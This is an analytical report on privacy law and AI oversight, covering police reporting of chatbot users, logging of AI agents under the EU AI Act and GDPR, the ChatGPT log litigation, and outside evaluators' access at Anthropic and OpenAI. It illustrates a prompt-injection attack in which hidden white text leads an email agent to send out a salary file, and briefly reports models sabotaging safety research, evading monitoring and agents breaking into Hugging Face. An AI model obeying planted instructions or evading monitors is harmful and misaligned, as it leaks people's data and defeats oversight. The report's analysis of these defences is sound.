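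British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have found in June 2025 and what the law would have let them do. OpenAI's statement that it would report the account today is weak evidence for its new criteria, because the company already knew how the case ended when it revised or explained them. A more informative test would be to apply the new criteria to a large set of old bans and count how many users OpenAI would have reported to the police.

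#### What false reports do

Reports of child abuse images give some idea of how many false reports to expect. Of the 4,192 reports that the Irish police received through NCMEC in 2020, they confirmed abuse material in 852, or about 20 percent, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The police found that 471 did not contain abuse material, and they kept data on people they had cleared. Reports of threatening text would probably be false more often, because an officer can check what a picture shows but has to guess what a person will do.

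Human review does not prevent every mistaken report. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's infected groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, according to a 2022 article in *The New York Times*. A police visit about suspected violence could end much worse, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis. If a classifier misreads one ethnic group's dialect more often than others, members of that group will also face more police visits to their homes.

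#### Will users stop confiding?

The best evidence on the effects of a duty to report comes from therapists' duty to warn, which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiff invokes. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states that imposed a mandatory duty to warn at different times, and estimated that the duty raised homicides by 5 percent. Patients may have concealed violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided violent patients. The result comes from a single comparison of states, which differ in many other ways, but it shows that a duty to report could increase deaths as well as reduce privacy.

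*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by about a fifth after the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US government. Readers had done nothing wrong by opening those pages, and few probably expected a visit from the police. Chatbot users who hear that a company reports people may be even more cautious, since they type far more revealing things. If a user stops mentioning violent thoughts, the chatbot has no chance to calm them down or suggest help. The most determined attackers can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees what they type.

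These risks are a reason to lower the threshold in stages. A company can offer a crisis line on slight evidence, have a trained reviewer read the chat on somewhat stronger evidence, and contact the police only about users who seem to intend real violence, whether or not they have named a date. OpenAI's new criteria are closer to this approach, though they still refer to an imminent risk.

Outsiders cannot yet judge whether any company makes good decisions about reporting users to the police. Bill C-34 would reveal how often companies alert the police, but a count of alerts does not show how many were justified. The police would also have to tell the company or a regulator what they found when they followed up.

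## Logging what AI systems do

An AI agent can cause harm that none of its users planned, and investigators can work out what happened only if somebody recorded what the agent read and did. Most people in these records have never used the agent. The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems, and that requirement answers most of the privacy objections to those logs. But most agents are not high-risk, and a company that logs them voluntarily has to justify the logs under the GDPR.

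### A morning's email

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to sort the morning's email and draft replies to anything urgent. The inbox holds 40 messages from 28 people, with 9 others copied and 12 more mentioned in the text. One message contains an instruction to send the company's salary file to an outside address. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the manager can't see it, but the agent reads it and sends the file. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

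| Part of the log | What it contains that morning | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Codes for the agent and the session, the manager's account, times | Which agent acted, when, and for whom |
| Prompt | The manager's request | The manager did not ask the agent to send the file |
| Tool calls | 40 messages opened, one file attached, one message sent | The order of events |
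| Messages and files opened | The text of the emails and the salary file | Where the hidden instruction came from |
| Written reasoning | The agent's notes on each message | Whether the agent mistook the instruction for the manager's |
| Results | Drafts, sent messages, errors | What left the company |

Fifty people appear in the inbox, and 49 of them never used the agent. The salary file adds everyone on the payroll.

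The agent can also infer sensitive information about people and record it in its written reasoning. If an employee asks for two mornings off for medical appointments and then asks about parental leave, the agent may note that she is probably pregnant. Under the Court of Justice rulings on inferred data, that note is probably health data even if it is wrong.

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large American technology companies in the EU, raised the problem of other people's data. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) warns that people who write to someone with an email agent probably don't know that the agent exists. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could reach, but they promised the regulator not to. The statement covers training and not logs, but the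 people who write to the manager probably don't know about the log either.

The company could protect them by logging only the events. The log would then show that the agent opened message 23, opened the salary file and sent it out. An investigator would see the leak but not its cause, and couldn't search other inboxes for the same hidden instruction.

### What the AI Act will require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the log must capture events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, post-market monitoring by the provider, and monitoring by the deployer. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)). Banks keep theirs with the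 records that financial services law requires.

For most systems, the Act doesn't specify what a log entry must contain, so it doesn't clearly require anyone to store full prompts or documents. But logs for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people in a crowd, must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the staff who verified the result. They don't have to include images that produced no match, which protects passers-by but means that an investigator with only the minimum log can't check whether the software missed someone.

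The logging duties, like the duty to check data for bias, start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the European Union's amending regulation, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The manager's email agent is not a high-risk system, so none of these duties will apply to it. They would apply if the manager used an agent to filter job applications. The same software could therefore be subject to a six-month logging duty for one task and to none for another.

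Both retention articles set the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, particularly data protection law. This exception probably covers only specific rules that set a different period and orders from a data protection authority. On a broader reading, it would also cover the GDPR's general principles, and a company could delete a log after two weeks if the storage limitation principle supported that. The minimum would then mean very little. A company can satisfy both readings by keeping the events for six months and deleting names and message text sooner, where the three purposes allow it.

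The unpublished joint guidelines on the two laws could settle the matter, but Roccia's account of the topics an EDPB official previewed in June does not mention logs.

Six months is also short compared with the ten years that a provider must keep its technical documentation. If a rejected applicant complains after a year, the authorities can find out how the hiring tool was designed, but the record of what it did with that person's application may have been deleted.

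### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" already have a related duty. The Act presumes this status when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

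Article 55 doesn't mention logs or set a retention period. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to keeping the data they gather about an incident for at least five years. But a company can only have a log of the incident if it was already recording the session before it knew anything was wrong. The duty to document incidents clearly supports keeping the record of an agent that broke into a server, but it gives much weaker support for recording every agent's work in case one does.

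The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Without logs, a company asked for its number of incidents could count only those that somebody else noticed.

The July 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists these retention orders alongside inspections and demands for access. The orders can cover systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for areas like policing and finance. The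 system does not have to be high-risk. For instance, an order could preserve evidence about compliance with the new ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

The regulation doesn't limit how long an order can last, and the AI Office can fine a company that disobeys. The regulation allows the AI Office to use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act. But the retained conversations stay with the company, and the police or a plaintiff may ask for them.

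The orders may also miss much of what businesses do with AI. The AI Office supervises a system's provider, but it supervises the deployer only when both belong to the same company. Some large customers now store their own conversations under the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026. For those customers, an order to Anthropic would probably preserve the alerts but not the text of the conversations, and a national authority would have to approach the customer for the text.

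### What a legal duty changes

When EU law requires a company to keep a log, the company has one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing the personal data in it. The requirement also limits what the people recorded in the log can demand.

| | Log that the AI Act requires | Voluntary log |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Legal obligation | Usually legitimate interest |
| Can a person object? | No | Yes, and the company must then show compelling grounds |
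| Can a person have the data erased? | Not while the duty lasts | Yes, if the objection succeeds or the company no longer needs the data |
| How long may the company keep it? | At least six months | As long as it can show a need |
| Does the Article 9 ban on sensitive data apply? | Yes | Yes |

A duty to keep logs covers only what the log needs for its purposes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) take this approach to the Digital Services Act's duty to protect children online. That duty can be a legal basis for processing personal data if the company demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate, but it does not by itself justify permanently storing a user's age. By analogy, an employer that must log its hiring tool could record each applicant's score and the version of the tool that produced it, but would need a separate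 reason to keep copies of everything the tool read.

Sensitive data remain a problem even in required logs, because a legal obligation doesn't lift the Article 9 ban and Article 12 lacks the safeguards that the public-interest exception requires. A hiring tool will read CVs that mention a disability or trade union membership, and its log may repeat those details. A regulator is unlikely to punish a company for keeping a log that the AI Act requires, but it could ask why the log includes information about an applicant's disability.

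Voluntary logs are harder to defend against erasure requests. Suppose an employee whose sick note was in the manager's inbox learns about the agent and asks the company to erase her data. The company can argue that it needs the log to detect attacks like the hidden instruction. This is a good reason to keep the log for a few weeks, but it gets weaker as the weeks pass without an incident. The argument is also stronger for keeping the record that the agent opened her message than for keeping the message itself.

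The company's position improves if it discovers the leak in time, because the GDPR lets it refuse erasure where it needs the data to bring or defend legal claims. A similar exception lifts the Article 9 ban. American law goes further and requires a company that expects a lawsuit to stop deleting relevant evidence. Neither rule justifies keeping every log in case somebody sues one day.

Operators of high-risk systems are in this weaker position too until their logging duties begin, so companies that prepare early will be logging voluntarily.

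### The ChatGPT logs

*The New York Times* and other newspapers sought an order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's logs because they wanted its answers as evidence of how often ChatGPT repeated their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the order on 13 May 2025, telling OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" the logs, according to the ruling quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case*.

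The order covered deleted chats as well as temporary chats, which OpenAI normally erases automatically. OpenAI objected that it would have to abandon long-standing privacy norms. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection and suggested that the user agreement already allowed retention for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. Business customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI stored none of their conversations.

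An American court order does not by itself override European users' right to erasure, because a legal obligation under the GDPR has to come from EU or national law. OpenAI would have had to rely on legitimate interest and the exception for legal claims. Those might justify keeping a sample, but they are weak grounds for keeping every deleted chat of people who had nothing to do with the newspapers. A retention order from the AI Office would create such a legal obligation.

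OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and it resumed its normal deletion practices. It still had to keep what it had already saved.

#### Twenty million conversations

In a separate dispute, the newspapers demanded to read a sample of chats from between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. They asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI later resisted handing over even those in full, citing its users' privacy.

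On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* reports that OpenAI had until 14 November, or seven days after it finished removing identities. Wang refused to pause the order and, in December, refused to reconsider it. She reasoned that OpenAI had not shown how users were at risk, given the removal of identities and a protective order that limits who may see the logs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

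By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, and the newspapers complained that they could hardly use it. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, they say OpenAI replaced conversation identifiers with hashed codes and made billions of redactions, which removed the names of newspapers and journalists. If all those redactions were in the 20 million chats, the average chat had a hundred or more. A journalist's name is personal data, but a newspaper would also search for it to find its own articles.

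In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. She postponed deciding whether to punish the company (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The newspapers asked for sanctions again in July. One of their lawyers accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)).

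The new request relied on an OpenAI engineer's testimony from April. In the newspapers' account of it, reported by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million anonymised chats before the newspapers sued and had searched them internally for copied text, yet told the court that such searches would be burdensome and would threaten privacy. The newspapers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of outputs despite the preservation order. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

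The case is unfinished. In November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether training on the articles was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The request for sanctions also appears to be undecided.

If the newspapers' account is right, a company can keep anonymised chats for its own purposes and still cite users' privacy when outsiders ask for them. Either way, the case shows that a promise to delete chats gives users only limited protection. Courts accepted the removal of identities as a reason to release the chats, and the preservation order could affect every customer except those whose chats OpenAI had never stored.

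### Logging the staff who work with agents

When an employee works with an agent, the log also records the employee. To tell whether an agent deleted a database on its own initiative, an investigator has to see what the employee told it to do. The log can clear an innocent employee, but it also shows when she started work, how often she asked for help and what she asked.

The European Court of Human Rights set limits on workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian company had read an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on an account meant for customers, and dismissed him for using it personally. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not checked whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. It also told courts to consider whether the employer had good reasons and whether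 less intrusive monitoring would have been enough. An employer that logs AI agents for security should therefore tell staff what the log contains and who may open it.

In Germany the employer also needs the agreement of the works council, the staff's elected representatives, before it introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to any technology capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In January 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what anyone typed. An employer that supplies an agent and keeps its logs would probably need the council's agreement, so the law makes the setup with the least oversight the easiest to introduce.

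A works council will usually want a written promise that managers won't use the logs to judge employees' performance. This would barely hinder a safety investigation. Requiring a council representative to be present whenever anyone opens a log would hinder it more, because an AI agent could keep copying files while investigators waited for the representative. The parties can solve this by letting the security team open logs without a representative in an emergency and report to the council afterwards. Their agreement must still comply with the GDPR, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024.

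The AI Act also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and it lets member states and collective agreements protect workers more strongly. AI that evaluates workers' performance is itself on the high-risk list, so software that scores staff from their agent logs would need to keep its own log.

Outside the EU, the main requirement is usually notice. New York State makes employers tell new staff in writing that they monitor email and internet use, and Ontario requires employers with 25 or more employees to have a written monitoring policy. The UK's regulator expects employers to warn staff and to assess the risks before intrusive monitoring. An American employer can therefore log almost everything an agent and its user do on company systems once it has told the user, but that notice isn't given to the 49 other people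 whose messages are in the manager's inbox.

### Log designs and what they cost an investigator

A company can keep a log but make it less intrusive. The usual methods protect people against different risks, and each makes the log less useful to investigators.

| Design | What it protects against | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised fields | Casual reading by staff | The ability to search by name, and sometimes to link events |
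| Tiered retention | Long storage of private text | The text, when an incident comes to light late |
| Separate keys | One person reading the log alone | Time, and all the text if a key is lost |
| Logged access | Secret misuse of the log | Very little, though the access log is another staff record |

#### Pseudonymised fields

Replacing the manager's account name with a code is easy because it always appears in the same field. Names inside emails are harder, because software has to find them first. Suppose it catches 95 percent of them and each of the 49 people appears six times. The chance that at least one mention of a person survives is

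1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent

so about 13 of the 49 would still be named somewhere. Stronger software would miss fewer, but if it removes anything that resembles a name, it may remove evidence too, as the newspapers complained about OpenAI's sample.

The company also has to choose how long a code lasts. If the sender of message 23 always has the same code, an investigator can see that three earlier leaks followed that person's emails. But a permanent code lets anyone with access build a profile of the sender, and a colleague might recognise the sender from it. If the codes change every day, only someone with the table that connects them can build that profile or link the leaks to one sender.

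#### Tiered retention

Under tiered retention, the company deletes the text early and keeps the event records for longer. Suppose it keeps text for 30 days and event records for 180, and incidents are discovered after 60 days on average. If incidents are discovered at a constant average rate, the chance of discovering one within t days is 1 − e^(−t/60).

Text and events available: 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39 percent

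Events only: about 56 percent

Nothing left: e^(−3) ≈ 5 percent

In more than half of the cases, the investigator of the email leak would know that message 23 came before the leak but couldn't read the message. Keeping text for 90 days would let the investigator read it in 78 percent of cases, but would triple the amount of private text stored.

It is usually better to keep the text of suspicious sessions only. Software could flag any session in which an agent sends a file to a new outside address, and set that session's text aside. If such rules caught 70 percent of incidents as they happened, the investigator would have the text in

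0.70 + 0.30 × 0.39 ≈ 82 percent

of cases, even though the company deleted everything else after 30 days. This is slightly better than keeping everybody's text for 90 days and much easier to defend under the GDPR. The weakness is that the rules catch only the kinds of incident that somebody foresaw.

#### Separate keys and logged access

A company can encrypt the logged text and divide the key between, say, the security team and the data protection officer, so that neither can read it alone. This strongly protects against snooping by a manager, but it delays an urgent investigation until both key holders are available.

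Encryption also helps with erasure. To show that nobody has altered a log, engineers often add to each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, which links the entries in a chain. Deleting one entry breaks the chain, and an investigator can't easily tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. If the company encrypts each person's text with a separate key, it can grant an erasure request by destroying that key. The chain stays intact, and the log still shows that the agent opened a message at 9:14. However, the company has to manage thousands of keys, and an investigator who needs the erased text a week later can't read it either. When an email is about several people, the company also has to decide whose request can erase it.

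Recording who opens the log is the cheapest protection, and every company that keeps a log should probably do it. An access record deters misuse but doesn't prevent it, and it works only if somebody independent checks it. An engineer who is under investigation and can see the access record will learn from it that the investigation has begun, so the company should store the record where its engineers can't look.

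## Giving outside evaluators and regulators access to the data

Companies mostly check their own work when they use bias tests, misuse scans and agent logs. To verify the results, an outsider needs to see at least some of the same records. Under the GDPR, each additional reader of personal data is a further disclosure. But AI companies that withhold information about their models from outsiders cite commercial reasons more often than legal ones.

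### Why outsiders need more than a summary

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low. But after seeing unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring responded, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested, and that two ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

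Tests of the finished model can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Evaluators therefore want records of training and of how a company's staff use models before release.

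Letting an evaluator read a user's conversation is a disclosure even if no copy leaves the company. The company needs a legal ground, a purpose compatible with the one it collected the data for, and a privacy notice that lists the kinds of outsiders who receive users' data. An evaluator that decides for itself how to use the data also needs its own legal ground.

Each organisation that keeps a copy is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. If evaluators read the records at the company's offices, they don't need a second copy.

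### Is an auditor another party?

Condition (d) of the EU AI Act's Article 4a requires that the sensitive data used in a bias test "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". The Act doesn't define "other parties", so it is unclear whether an employer may show its ethnicity data to an audit firm it has hired.

On a strict reading, the audit firm is another party, whoever it works for. The legislators could have used the GDPR's defined term, "third parties", but chose different words. "Otherwise accessed" seems to cover even an auditor who reads the file on a screen in the employer's office. Article 4a is also an exception to a ban, and courts usually interpret such exceptions narrowly.

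On a looser reading, "third party" has the same meaning as in the GDPR, which excludes processors. The employer could then hire the auditor as a processor working on its instructions. Condition (c) supports this reading, because it limits access to "authorised persons" with duties of confidentiality but doesn't require them to be employees. The Act's preamble also accepts that companies may use outside services to verify how they manage their data. And the strict reading would apparently stop an employer from storing the file with a cloud company, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

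The looser reading seems better, but it helps independent auditors less than it appears to. A processor that sets its own purposes for the data becomes a controller, and therefore another party. An auditor can probably choose its own statistical tests and remain a processor, but not if it decides on its own to examine religion as well as ethnicity, or to keep the file to test next year's version of the tool. An auditor can work on the employer's instructions and still meet New York's independence rule, which excludes auditors who helped to build or use the tool. An auditor sent by a trade union or a rejected applicant would not be working on the employer's instructions, so it would have no access under either reading.

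#### Auditing from totals

An employer can avoid the problem by running the auditor's code itself and sending back only totals, but the auditor then has to trust that the employer's data file is accurate. The hiring tool in the earlier example selected 12 of 60 minority applicants (20 percent) and 162 of the other 540 (30 percent). If the employer moved 20 rejected minority applicants into the majority group before running the code, the totals would show selection rates of 30 percent for minority applicants and about 29 percent for the majority.

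Minority: 12 / 40 = 30 percent

Others: 162 / 560 ≈ 29 percent

The file still contains 600 people but no longer shows the disparity. If the auditor could compare the employer's records with the original answers of 30 randomly chosen applicants, it would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one altered record, and with 100 applicants, about a 98 percent chance. On the strict reading, the employer is not allowed to let the auditor make that comparison.

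The auditor could instead ask the applicants about their ethnicity directly. A contact list is not in itself special category data, so condition (d) doesn't stop the employer from sharing one, although the employer still needs an ordinary legal ground to do so. Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, so an independent auditor would need the applicants' explicit consent. Consent given to an auditor is easier to defend than consent given to an employer, because the auditor can't turn anyone down for a job. The answers may still be unrepresentative.

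A cautious European employer will probably commission an audit based on totals, at least until a court or the delayed joint guidelines settle what "other parties" means. Such an audit can reveal the employer's arithmetic mistakes but not falsified records.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The main AI companies began voluntarily admitting outside evaluators to their offices in late 2026. Contracts determine what each evaluator may see.

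On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work on Anthropic's equipment with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic screens them off from the rest of METR. It withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls within them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. METR may say publicly how much access it actually had.

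OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), each gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its assessment, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

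NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models. They may read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused.

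Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

#### What happens to user data

Excluding customer data does little to limit METR's current research, which is mostly about how models behave in training and inside Anthropic. It would be a much bigger problem for an evaluator checking misuse detection, because without customers' conversations, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of its bans are mistakes or how many attacks its classifiers miss.

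Transluce's published terms don't mention user data. The transcripts it will read come from training and testing, so most of them probably don't involve customers. Apollo's assessment is more likely to expose personal data, because it covers relevant training data and OpenAI's internal use of its models. OpenAI trains on many consumers' chats unless they opt out, and records of internal use contain what its employees typed. The evaluators could do much of this work on text with names removed, but they would still need to be able to follow a single session from beginning to end.

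### Privacy or trade secrecy?

An AI company can usually choose to share its own secrets with an evaluator, but it can't waive its customers' rights. If it handles data as a business customer's processor, it needs that customer's permission before showing the data to anyone else. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the company would also need an exception, such as the users' consent, to give an evaluator the text of American users' chats.

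| What the company withholds | Whom this mainly protects | Could the company choose to share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data (Anthropic) | Customers and the people they write about | Only as privacy law and its contracts allow |
| Privileged legal material (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Yes, but it might lose the privilege |
| Model architecture (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Yes |
| Results on internal-only models (OpenAI, from publication) | OpenAI | Yes |

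Anthropic withholds architectural details because evaluators also work with its competitors and might accidentally disclose them, and because the details seldom matter for judging risk. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic will share them where they do matter. This is a reasonable commercial precaution, unrelated to privacy law.

Anthropic was equally open about its reasons in a dispute with a British parliamentary committee. The company had removed parts of METR's published report on how much AI was speeding up research there. In a letter on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the committee that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The letter doesn't mention privacy. Anthropic refused to show the information even to the committee, and conceded that this makes METR's work harder to verify.

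The argument about helping other developers is partly about safety, since Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down, but it also suits Anthropic commercially because it has competitors. Readers can't judge how much weight the argument deserves without seeing the redacted information, but an independent person who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions could. Transluce's agreement provides for something similar, since the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, although that committee belongs to the organisation under review.

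Vague contract terms make it easier to confuse the two reasons. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could mean a user's medical history or an embarrassing test result. Apollo's terms are better on this point, since they don't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee's serious concern may therefore be left out of the public report.

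A contract could reduce this confusion by requiring the company to label every redaction as personal data, legal privilege, security or trade secrecy. If the reason is personal data, the evaluator could ask for the passage with the names removed.

### When the evaluator wants privacy

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private test questions. A model trained on leaked questions may reproduce memorized answers, so those questions would no longer measure whether it can reason.

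The foundation refused because it wanted to protect the accuracy of its test. No privacy law prevented it from agreeing, since puzzles are not personal data. Relying on a promise from Anthropic not to train on the questions would have meant trusting the company whose model it was testing. As a result, the public went without an independent score. A government laboratory that tests models with classified questions about weapons would have even more reason to refuse.

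Anthropic could agree not to retain approved evaluators' conversations. The risk of misuse would be small, because Anthropic would know who the evaluators were and what they planned to test. If Anthropic insisted on a record, the evaluators could store the conversations themselves, as some large customers now do. They would still have to trust Anthropic's software with their questions.

### What the law lets outsiders see

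Voluntary access ends when the company wants it to. EU law provides several routes that don't depend on the company's agreement.

| Route | Who gets access | What they can verify | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Whether a system's data and documents support the provider's claims | Sensitive data that the provider has already deleted |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office and experts it appoints | How a model behaves and whether its provider meets its duties | Conversations that only customers store |
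| Digital Services Act | Vetted researchers | The risks that very large platforms create for the public | Services that the Commission has not designated |

#### Regulators under the AI Act

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on high-risk systems, can demand a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need them. They may inspect the data remotely. They can also demand the source code, but only if it is necessary and they have exhausted the other ways of checking. Providers cannot refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, because the authorities must keep what they learn confidential. These powers will matter most from December 2027, when the main duties for listed high-risk uses begin.

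Condition (d) of Article 4a probably doesn't prevent regulators from seeing the data, since the same Act requires the provider to give them its data. Condition (e), which requires deletion, is the greater obstacle. If an employer's vendor has corrected a bias and erased the ethnicity data, an inspector will find a written justification and perhaps some totals, but won't be able to repeat the test. A provider could help by keeping the code and a detailed record of the results.

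For general-purpose models, the AI Office can request documents and test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It may also appoint independent experts to do the testing. An organisation like METR could therefore test a company's model under a legal mandate rather than by invitation, and the company couldn't narrow the scope of the tests. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' access, funding and independence.

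#### Researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, need the data and can protect it. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

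This route suits a study of whether a search engine's AI answers mislead voters. It doesn't cover a chatbot company's training runs, and it covers a standalone chatbot only if the Commission designates the service. Researchers must also comply with the GDPR. But they choose their own questions and must publish their results free of charge, which neither METR's contract nor a regulator's inspection guarantees.

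#### On-site and query-only access

A legal right to data doesn't settle how outside evaluators will see it. In a secure room, they can read individual transcripts, compare them with the company's account of an incident and ask why a record is missing, while the company or regulator can stop anyone from taking copies away. A secure room is the best arrangement for checking agent logs or flagged conversations, but evaluators still depend on whoever runs it to provide the right records.

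With query-only access, the evaluator sends a calculation and receives the answer without reading anyone's record, but a careful series of queries can still reveal one. If 12 minority applicants passed, and only 11 passed when the evaluator left out a particular person, then that person belongs to the minority and passed. The host can prevent this by adding random noise to the answers, as in differential privacy. For the group of 60 applicants, noise with ε = 0.5 would raise the margin of error on the selection rate from about 10 percentage points to 14, but it would hardly change the margin for a group of 10,000.

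Evaluators can also send queries to a model, which usually exposes no stored user data. That is enough to check whether a chatbot gives different medical advice in different dialects. But reproducing another evaluator's result can require the model's weights, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October. She added that someone who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent. To learn what an agent did inside a company, the evaluator has to read that company's logs, and most of the people named in them will not know who the evaluator is.
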